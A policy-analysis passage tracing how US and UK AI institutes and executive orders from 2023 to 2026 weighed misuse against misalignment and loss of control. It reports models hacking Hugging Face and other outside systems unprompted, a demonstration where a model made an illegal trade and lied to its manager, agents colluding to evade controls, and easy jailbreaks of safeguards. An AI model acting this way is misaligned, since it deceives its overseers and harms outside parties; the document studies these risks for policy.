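More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the July draft. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) supported the draft overall in its *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024). The software trade association SIIA wanted NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where it could not yet offer technical guidance.

Two sets of comments raised issues close to the problem of models that act on their own, though both proposals would have fitted within guidelines on misuse. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, recommended that monitoring after release take account of AI agents, which pursue complex goals with few explicit instructions. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) raised the concern that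 misuse might spread from one agent to the next in systems made up of several.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people, acknowledged that the draft dealt only with misuse and looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment (MIRI, 2024). It also pointed out that these dangers can compound each other. For example, a malicious group might run a powerful model without proper security or use it to speed up reckless AI development.

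MIRI's main objection concerned measurement. It suggested firm numerical limits, such as a rule against any deployment with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths, but conceded that there was no good way to tell whether a model had crossed one. For the most severe risks, it therefore recommended that developers present a full argument that the model is safe, for independent experts to assess. It worried that companies would otherwise use weak arguments to claim that they met the limits, and that these arguments would become standard for misaligned systems, where they would be even less valid. If so, guidance written for misuse could do some harm when developers apply it to misalignment.

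Commenters pointed out the same gap in the January draft. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy called the focus on misuse appropriate but asked NIST for a companion document on technical risks such as misalignment and loss of control.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) made the most practical suggestion, which was to treat the model itself as a possible insider. The draft already advised developers to consider insiders, meaning staff who might steal a model or help an attacker. An agent with permission to work on a company's systems might gradually go beyond its task, or even collude with other agents to get around controls. A few added lines would have given developers a reason to watch the model as well as its users. They would not have explained how to test a model's intentions, and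 the commenters themselves called the research underdeveloped.

The Center for Democracy & Technology considered it impractical for one document to cover every risk. That is a fair defence of the misuse guidelines as one volume in a series, but a weaker one of NIST's output as a whole, because NIST did not announce a companion on misalignment in either draft.

The guidelines appear never to have become final. Comments on the January draft closed on 15 March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order that commissioned it. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still calls the text a "draft guide" and describes it as active as of August 2025.

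### The national security memorandum

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024, between the two drafts. Much of it concerns how the government should use AI and protect the American AI industry. Section 3.3 covers risks from the models themselves, and its opening mentions both "deliberate misuse and accidents".

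The section made the US institute the government's main contact for testing leading models before and after release. Companies would take part voluntarily. The institute's tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", along with other risks as appropriate. Within 180 days, it was to try to test at least two models before their release for the ability to:

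- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities

The last two items and the reference to system autonomy bring the memorandum closer to addressing loss of control than either draft of the guidelines. Tests of autonomy provide useful evidence about this risk because a model that cannot act for long without help is unlikely to escape human control.

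The phrase about malicious behaviour is ambiguous in the same way as the order's third danger. The malice could be that of a user who gives a model a harmful goal and leaves it to work, or the model's own. The distinction hardly matters for the test, because the memorandum calls for an assessment of capabilities. A tester could fully satisfy the instruction by setting a harmful task and seeing whether the model completed it unaided. The memorandum does not address whether the model would ever choose such a task.

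The memorandum's instructions for guidance are narrower than those for testing. The institute had 180 days to issue guidance to developers on five listed topics:

- measuring capabilities relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and automated cyber-attacks
- dealing with societal risks, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people
- preventing "malicious or improper use"
- testing whether safety and security measures work
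- managing risk throughout a model's development and release

The first three items on the list concern misuse. The other two are general enough to include misalignment, though they do not mention it. The list omits autonomy, so the institute was to test for it but did not have to tell developers how to measure it or how to respond to a worrying result. The list was open-ended, so the institute could have added autonomy, but it did not do so in the January draft, which cites the memorandum as one of its foundations.

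The table shows the section's main tasks. All of the deadlines fell after the change of president on 20 January 2025.

| Task | Agency | Deadline | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to run classified tests of cyber threats | National Security Agency | 21 February 2025 | Misuse |
| Ability to test for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy | 21 February 2025 | Mainly misuse |
| Tests of at least two leading models | US institute | 22 April 2025 | Misuse, with some tests of autonomy |
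| Guidance for developers | US institute | 22 April 2025 | Mainly misuse |
| First nuclear and radiological evaluation of a leading model | Energy | 22 April 2025 | Mainly misuse |
| Plan for classified tests of chemical and biological threats | Energy, Homeland Security and the US institute | 22 May 2025 | Misuse |
| Pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy | 21 July 2025 | Misuse |
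| First yearly report to the president on safety tests | US institute | 21 July 2025 | Either |
| Research on AI safety and trustworthiness | Eight agencies | None | Either |

All the classified testing was about weapons and cyber-attacks. The National Security Agency was to measure how far AI systems could speed up cyber operations "if misused", and the chemical and biological tests concerned "deliberate" threats. There was a good reason to leave misalignment out of the classified work, since researchers can study deception without state secrets, while testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons requires secret information that a company does not have. That does not explain why the unclassified guidance left out autonomy.

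The last row of the table is the most relevant to misalignment. The memorandum directed eight agencies to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness. It listed interpretability among the topics this "may include", along with privacy technology and the labelling of AI-made content, so an agency could comply without funding any interpretability research. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, which might one day reveal a hidden goal that the model's behaviour does not. The memorandum set no deadline or budget for the safety research, but for nuclear testing it specified that the first evaluation should be complete within 30 days of the Energy Department receiving a model.

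In November 2024 the US institute set up a task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, to coordinate testing across the government. It included the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and the National Institutes of Health. Its stated subjects were nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. They did not include system autonomy, which the memorandum had listed a month earlier.

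### The joint tests with the United Kingdom

The US institute had begun testing models before the memorandum appeared. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. It then tested two models jointly with the UK institute. The results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November, and those for OpenAI's o1 in December.

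Both sets of tests covered biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development. The tests of Claude also covered its safeguards. Staff asked the models questions, gave them practical tasks to complete with software tools, and compared the results with those of earlier models.

o1 did better than the earlier models on a set of public hacking challenges. Testers usually got past Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its training to refuse. In its January draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that models in the two institutes' joint pilot studies did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run computer code and specialist biology software. A test that withholds such tools can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Much more capable systems have since replaced both models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

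The biology and safeguard tests were about misuse, and the cyber tests mostly were too. The tests of software and AI development came closest to addressing loss of control, because a model that can do AI research might help build more capable successors with little human involvement. But these tests measured how well the models performed, and a model inclined to deceive its developers, resist correction or exceed its instructions could have received the same scores as one that was not. The institutes did not report testing whether either model would do these things given the chance.

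## US policy after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled other Biden decisions as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. Congress had never written the contents of the Biden order into law, so Trump could end them by executive order.

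### What lapsed and what came back

President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 mainly removed a reporting duty. Developers no longer had to tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs, the security of their model weights or the results of their red-team tests. The order had also been the basis for the department's proposed rule on quarterly reports. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model lapsed too, including the clause on evading human control.

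Trump commissioned the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) three days after revoking the Biden order. The plan gives the administration's reason for the revocation, which is that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is an objection to regulating companies at all, and it applies to rules on misuse as much as to rules on misalignment.

Some of the policies against misuse soon returned. The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, again called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It was stricter than before in calling for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also put an agency in charge of testing models for weapons and cyber risks. Neither the plan nor the executive order that followed in 2026 revived the clause on evading human control or the request for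 results of self-replication tests.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute was being renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators.

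Much of the institute's work continued. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, and write security guidelines for AI systems. Its new tasks included comparing American systems with those of adversaries and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The Commerce Department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had given the institute the same three subjects and a fourth, system autonomy. The department's statement mentions neither system autonomy nor loss of control.

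The words "such as" leave the list open, so CAISI could add autonomy without new instructions. But "demonstrable" favours dangers that already have established tests, when CAISI was the obvious agency to develop tests for the others. This has been less of an obstacle since 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and demonstrated the risk of a model hacking on its own initiative.

One item in CAISI's remit does concern how models behave, which is to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Such a model works against its users but does what its developer wanted, so this is sabotage and not misalignment. The testing problem is similar, however, because in both cases the tester has to find behaviour that the model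 doesn't show in ordinary use. Staff who learn to find backdoors in a Chinese model should therefore be better at finding unintended behaviour in an American one, if they are assigned to test for it.

### The AI Action Plan

Most of the plan is about growth: fewer regulations, more data centres, faster adoption and more exports. Its introduction also calls for stopping "malicious actors" from misusing or stealing American technology, and for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The first aim concerns misuse, and the second is broad enough that it could cover misalignment or almost any other risk.

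The White House expected the most powerful systems to bring new misuse risks from cyber-attacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. It wanted CAISI to test American models partly because they show what foreign adversaries will soon have. This reasoning works for capabilities such as hacking, which rivals' models will probably acquire too. It is much weaker for propensities, which depend on how each developer trains its models.

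The plan's short section on "interpretability, control, and robustness" is the part that bears on misalignment. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. In response, the plan proposes a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range technology projects.

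Interpretability is most directly relevant to hidden goals. AI researchers use "control" to mean measures that keep a system from doing damage even if its goals are wrong. The plan doesn't define the term, and a related item about a hackathon uses the phrase "use control", which sounds more like deciding who may use a system. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, so it mainly helps against attackers.

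The table shows who was to carry out the plan's main items on either danger.

| Recommended action | Agency | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Test leading American models for cyber and CBRNE risks | CAISI, with expert agencies | Misuse |
| Test adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence | CAISI, with national security agencies | Sabotage by a foreign developer |
| Make federally funded institutions use DNA suppliers that screen | None named | Misuse |
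| Help DNA suppliers share data on suspicious customers | White House science office | Misuse |
| Set up a centre for sharing information on AI security threats | Homeland Security | Mostly misuse |
| Include AI in standards for incident-response teams | NIST, including CAISI | Either |
| Research interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Mostly misalignment |
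| Make the same three subjects a priority in the national AI research plan | White House science office | Mostly misalignment |
| Hold a hackathon to test systems for transparency, use control and security flaws | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Either |

None of these items came with a deadline or funding. The closest thing to a timetable was a separate instruction for CAISI to hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year. However, an institution that ignored the DNA rule would presumably risk its federal research funding.

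On paper, the interpretability programme was as firm a commitment as the weapons tests. It also went further than the Biden administration's requests. The 2023 order did not assign anyone to this research, and the 2024 memorandum only listed interpretability among topics that agencies might choose. LawAI, a legal research group, specifically praised the section. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was also pleased, but said he wanted the programme to take on subjects that industry neglects, such as how several AI systems interact.

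The White House justified the research by its military value. It argued that unpredictable systems are hard to use "where lives are at stake" and that breakthroughs would let the armed forces use AI more fully. Given this aim, DARPA has good reason to study whether a system does what its operator wants, which is close to alignment, but less reason to study whether a system would resist being switched off, unless someone there decides that the first depends on the second. The plan calls for only one measurement of alignment, which is how closely Chinese models align with "Chinese Communist Party talking points".

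### Continuity or retreat

Observers disagreed about what the new name and plan meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie saw the institute's "core mission" continuing with support from both parties. On this view, the focus on misuse lasted because Republicans and Democrats both want the government to handle national security problems such as weapons and hacking. LawAI also thought guarding against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks should be a bipartisan priority.

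In an opinion article, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw the change of name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The administration's rhetoric often supported this reading. Vice President Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The law firm Steptoe noted that the phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the Action Plan, but found that the plan still addresses the subject as a matter of national security.

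The fate of the misuse measures is the best evidence that the administration retreated from obligations on companies in general, rather than only losing interest in misalignment. Companies no longer had to report the results of biological and cyber tests, just as they no longer had to report on self-replication. NIST's guidelines, which covered only misuse, seem to have remained a draft.

The tests that companies agreed to kept the subjects that mattered for national security. The government continued to examine those subjects, as MacKenzie says, but it gave up its power to require the tests, as Carvao says. Officials also included interpretability research in the plan because they saw AI's unpredictability as a military problem. This suggests that work on misalignment could win the administration's support when someone presented misalignment as a threat to the usefulness of AI.

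### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign a new order on advanced models on 21 May 2026, with technology executives in attendance. Fortune (2026) reported that he cancelled the event because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised version without a ceremony on 2 June. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days to examine a model. The final version gave it 30, which the law firm A&O Shearman described as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

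The official text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets up a review in the following steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
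4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Every step is voluntary for the company, and the order rules out any reading that would create a licence or a requirement for approval.

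The Biden order's definition covered models that were good at any of three things, including evading human control. The new order's definition covers only models that are good at hacking. A model with an exceptional ability to deceive its overseers but ordinary hacking skills would have met the old definition but not the new one. The gap may be small in practice, because a model needs cyber skills to break out of a test environment, and the models most able to do so will probably score well on the benchmark. Officials could then use their 30 days to study what such a model does when nobody tells it to attack, although nothing in the order calls for this.

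The timing of the review also suits misuse better. The review is scheduled by counting back from the date a company shares a model, which is when outsiders can first abuse it. But models can also do harm during testing, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), O'Brien wrote that companies use their strongest models internally first and may never release some of them, so he wanted the NSA to consider internal models explicitly. His colleague Theo Bearman asked for the threshold to include CBRN capabilities and the ability to automate AI research. The order was therefore narrower than its predecessor even as a policy on misuse.

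Section 4 of the order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". It mentions AI agents, but only as tools that a criminal uses. The lawyer Bahrad Sokhansanj points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. When a model chooses its own target, there may be no such human to prosecute.

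Unlike the Action Plan, the order set deadlines. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen the defences of government systems and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and 60 days to produce the benchmark and the voluntary framework. Funding was less certain, since the order depends on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funds for it for 2027. Officials were also instructed to look for existing grant programmes that could support AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities, but received no similar instruction about alignment research.

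That omission matters more because the order encourages government agencies, hospitals and local utilities to use advanced models for defence. As O'Brien argued, AI agents with access to critical systems bring their own risks, including alignment and control problems that still need basic research. He also recommended a reserve of experts with security clearance who could help in emergencies, including loss of control.

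The government did set a standard for the behaviour of the AI it uses for national security. A memorandum that Trump issued on 5 June, three days after the order, requires agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt for this purpose are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement covers misaligned systems as well as faulty ones. It applies only to systems the government uses, so it does not cover a company's internal models.

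The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as "encoding alignment with human values", to AI security. This fairly describes the language but overstates the Biden order's focus on alignment, since none of that order's tasks was devoted to it.

The voluntary framework was still confidential on 9 September 2026, so outsiders could not check whether it went further than the order. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent that day, a group of policy advocates urged Trump to publish it.

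### The White House accord

By then the administration faced a different kind of incident, in which models reached beyond test environments and attacked outside systems without being told to. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such cases. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. On 29 September Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new name for AI in general.

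*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as having four layers. Companies monitor their models through internal controls, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, the three subjects that had remained since 2024. It also covers models' alignment, both during training and after release. Companies are to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a promise about the models' own conduct. To keep it, a company would have had to watch for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in before any customer was involved.

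It is less clear what the auditors will examine. In Mascellino's account, they assess whether a company's controls work. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The second task is much harder. An auditor can confirm that a monitoring system is running and that staff respond to its alerts, but checking a model's behaviour against its designers' intentions requires propensity tests, which are still unreliable.

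The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility that some of its measures might one day become law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord includes alignment, whereas President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to report test results, did not list deception or alignment among the subjects.

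Many details were still undecided. Mascellino reported that the companies had agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times. Without agreed standards, it is hard to tell what a company must do to show that it is monitoring alignment.

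## The UK institute, from AI Safety to AI Security

The British government's main response to advanced AI was to create a public body that tests models, which it launched at the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit's documents show which dangers ministers had in mind at the start.

### The Bletchley summit

In its introduction to the summit, the UK government named misuse and loss of control as the two areas of focus but described misuse in more detail. It gave examples of what a "bad actor" might do with AI's help, such as carrying out biological or cyber-attacks or interfering with critical systems, but gave loss of control only one clause and no examples. The government left bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs to other international bodies and to each country's own policies. This was not quite consistent with its *Emerging processes for frontier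 AI safety* (2023), which had listed societal harms as a third risk for the meeting a few days before the summit.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse" or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is unusually direct for an official text because it names misalignment as a cause of loss of control. President Biden's executive order mentioned only the evasion of human control.

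The countries were especially concerned about such risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and where AI might amplify disinformation. Misuse is the obvious worry in all three areas, although a misaligned model could also hack. The countries encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". The declaration mentions the two dangers together throughout, but it creates no duty to address either.

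A smaller group made a more practical agreement on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies. China had joined the declaration but was not part of this group. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote in *Third progress report* (2024) that nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The new institute's access to unreleased models came from this agreement and depended on the companies' consent.

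### Four areas to test

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up earlier in 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, admitted in her foreword that some of the risks were contentious. She quoted I.J. Good, a codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

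The institute would test models, carry out research and share information. It would not regulate companies, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. It therefore created no legal duties for developers on either misuse or misalignment. Because its role was to gather evidence, its choice of tests is the best guide to its priorities.

The founding paper listed four areas for early tests. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) published a revised list, drawn up after talking to companies and academics.

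| Area in November 2023 | What it covered | Area in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation campaigns and getting weapons | Misuse, now limited to chemistry and biology and to cyber-attacks |
| Societal impacts | Psychological harm, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination and effects on democracy | Societal impacts, meaning effects on the people who use AI and on society |
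| System safety and security | How well safeguards withstand attack, including the theft of model weights | Safeguards |
| Loss of control | The ability to deceive operators, self-replicate or adapt to human attempts to intervene, and perhaps to help build more powerful systems | Autonomous systems, meaning the ability to self-replicate, persuade or deceive people, or build more capable models |

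The institute said it had limited itself to significant and plausible risks, and to areas where it had or could find the expertise. This explains the narrower list of misuses, but not why "loss of control" became "autonomous systems", which describes a kind of product rather than a danger. The new description also left out a model's ability to adapt when people try to intervene, which had been the item on the first list closest to resisting correction.

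The institute's written plans for testing had also dropped propensity, or what a system tends to do, by February 2024, a year before the institute changed its name. In one passage of the founding paper, the government promised to examine the "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control. But the same paper's detailed plan for loss of control mentions only abilities, and in February 2024 the institute defined an evaluation as an assessment of a system's capabilities.

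The institute did know that such tests were possible, because it had shown one to the delegates at Bletchley. Apollo Research, the safety organisation, had built a simulated company in which a language model managed a portfolio of shares:

1. The researchers told the model that insider trading is illegal.
2. A simulated employee put it under pressure by warning that the company might go bankrupt.
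3. A simulated colleague passed on a secret tip about a coming merger.
4. The researchers watched whether the model would trade on the tip, and what it would tell its manager afterwards.

The model made the illegal trade 70% of the time. When the manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it frequently lied. Nobody had told it to do either. The institute rightly warned that this was a single example and did not show how often models would behave this way in real use. Still, the experiment measured whether the model would break the law and lie about it, which a test of trading skill would have missed.

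The other demonstrations mostly concerned misuse. In one, the evaluation group METR told an AI agent to steal a student volunteer's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from. In another, the institute tested a series of models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

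The institute's hiring suggests somewhat different priorities from its list of tests. In February 2024, when the institute had 23 technical researchers, Hogarth announced that Geoffrey Irving would join as a research director. Irving had led a team at Google DeepMind working on how to align AI systems as they grow more capable. The government recruited him before it had published a programme of alignment research.

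### The first published tests

The institute ran its first published round of tests in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It tested five publicly available language models and replaced their names with colours. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* describes the test designs and results. Much stronger models have since replaced these five, so the scores are now useful only as a record of what the institute chose to measure.

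**Chemistry and biology.** Experts wrote more than 600 questions and kept them private. Some were written as if by a novice with mistaken ideas, and others as if by a specialist who wanted to work faster. The institute also asked people with PhDs or relevant work experience to answer questions, letting them search the web and spend up to an hour on each answer. Most of the models did about as well as these experts. One gave incomplete answers more often, and another was slightly weaker overall. When models were asked to write code for laboratory robots, their code sometimes used functions that did not exist.

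Another AI model marked the answers. It accepted fewer than 1% of the answers that human markers had judged wrong, but it was less reliable on answers that were partly right. Its agreement with the human markers was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between the human markers themselves, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

**Cyber-attacks.** The models attempted "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player gets past a security measure to find hidden text. There were 83 public puzzles for high-school students and 12 for university students, and the models had three attempts at each. The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles but made little progress with the university ones. The institute also wrote ten private puzzles to check whether the models had memorised published solutions. The models did about as well on these, so memorisation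 probably doesn't explain their results.

The institute tested models as agents by giving them software tools and leaving them to work alone. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a computer, would take a human expert less than an hour, and long ones could take four to 20 hours. Two models completed 20% to 40% of the short tasks, and a third model completed under 10%. None finished a long task. The models often planned well at first, then failed to test their work or correct early mistakes.

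To test safeguards, the institute put openly harmful questions to four of the models. Most refused most of the time, though one complied with up to 28% of the questions in the institute's private set. The testers then tried simple jailbreaks, with five attempts at each question, and every model complied at least once on almost every question. The same jailbreaks barely reduced the accuracy of answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, which suggests that the harmful answers were accurate too.

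Only the agent tests had much to do with misalignment. The institute justified them by citing the risks of misuse and of "inadvertent misalignment (the model doing things which humans did not intend)". But they measured only what a model could do, as did the joint tests with the US institute later in 2024.

In August 2024 the institute announced plans for a series of "safety cases" about loss of control and autonomy. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Writing one for a model that does not yet exist shows researchers what evidence is missing.

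### The new name

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris.

The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was entirely about misuse. It defined the institute's subject as serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and one of the team's first subjects would be how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would "not focus on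 bias or freedom of speech". The announcement did not mention loss of control, autonomous systems or alignment.

Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and said in the same sentence that its renewed focus would protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". This framing is plainly centred on misuse, since every danger it covers comes from a hostile person.

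Some readers took the omission of loss of control to mean that the institute had decided to drop it. Meyer wrote in Fortune (*U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, 2025) that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". That was a reasonable inference from the announcement alone. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* noted that the institute's existing remit included the risk of AI becoming autonomous.

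Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) repeated the list of misuses but added a warning from that year's International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves". He said that the country must not ignore such risks and that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Kyle (2025) gave the same warning in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee.

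Both texts treated misuse as a current security risk and models that cause harm by themselves as a future one. That was a defensible reading of the evidence in early 2025. It helps to explain why a press release about protecting the public from crime omitted misalignment, but it does not excuse leaving the subject out of a description of the institute's whole purpose.

### What the critics objected to

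Most of the published objections were not about misalignment. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought neglecting such harms might turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that if the government took no interest in the data companies train on, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms.

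The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, worried about the new ties to defence. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate how armed forces use AI. She argued that the most capable models have security flaws and can leak sensitive training data to an adversary. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would give such systems official approval before they were ready, and she wanted the testing to be independent of partnerships with industry. She had some reason for concern, because the government used the same press release to announce an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the British institute tests.

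Khlaaf's objection would also apply to misalignment. A tester that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding, whether it concerns a weak safeguard or a deceptive model.

Ayesha Bhatti criticised the rebrand from the opposite direction in the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025). She argued that the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks when it should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to help organisations put AI to use.

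Hogarth had in effect answered the first group of critics in advance by saying in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security", and Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. The record supports them on weapons and cyber-attacks, which were among the institute's subjects from the beginning, but not on bias. The founding paper listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test, and Hogarth himself had announced in February 2024 that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work on societal impacts.

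The institute had published results on bias. In one experiment, it asked a language model to recommend careers for invented teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, but only 13% of the time if they were less affluent. In the second case, it usually suggested becoming a historian. Kyle said that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it changed the institute's work.

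Whether loss of control counts as "security" depends on how broadly one uses the word. In everyday use, it suggests an attacker. Judging by their publications over the next few months, the institute's staff used it more broadly.

### The research agenda of May 2025

Less than a month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* named two dangers for which protection was falling behind: misuse by hostile actors and "developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems". The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, set out the full research programme, which has six risk domains.

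| Risk domain | What it covers | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | People using AI for malicious activity on computer systems | Misuse |
| Dual-use science | Models with advanced scientific skills that someone could misuse | Misuse |
| Criminal misuse | People using AI to commit or support other crimes | Misuse |
| Autonomous systems | Misuse that escalates out of control, and systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight | Both |
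| Societal resilience | Effects of wide adoption, such as overreliance, unstable markets and changes in the labour market | Mostly neither |
| Human influence | AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people | Either |

Three of the six domains are about misuse alone, and even the short definition of autonomous systems begins with misuse. Judging by this list alone, misuse appears to be the institute's top priority. The list also shows that Meyer was wrong to think the institute had given up on societal risks, because the institute added societal resilience as a new activity in 2025, though with no mention of bias.

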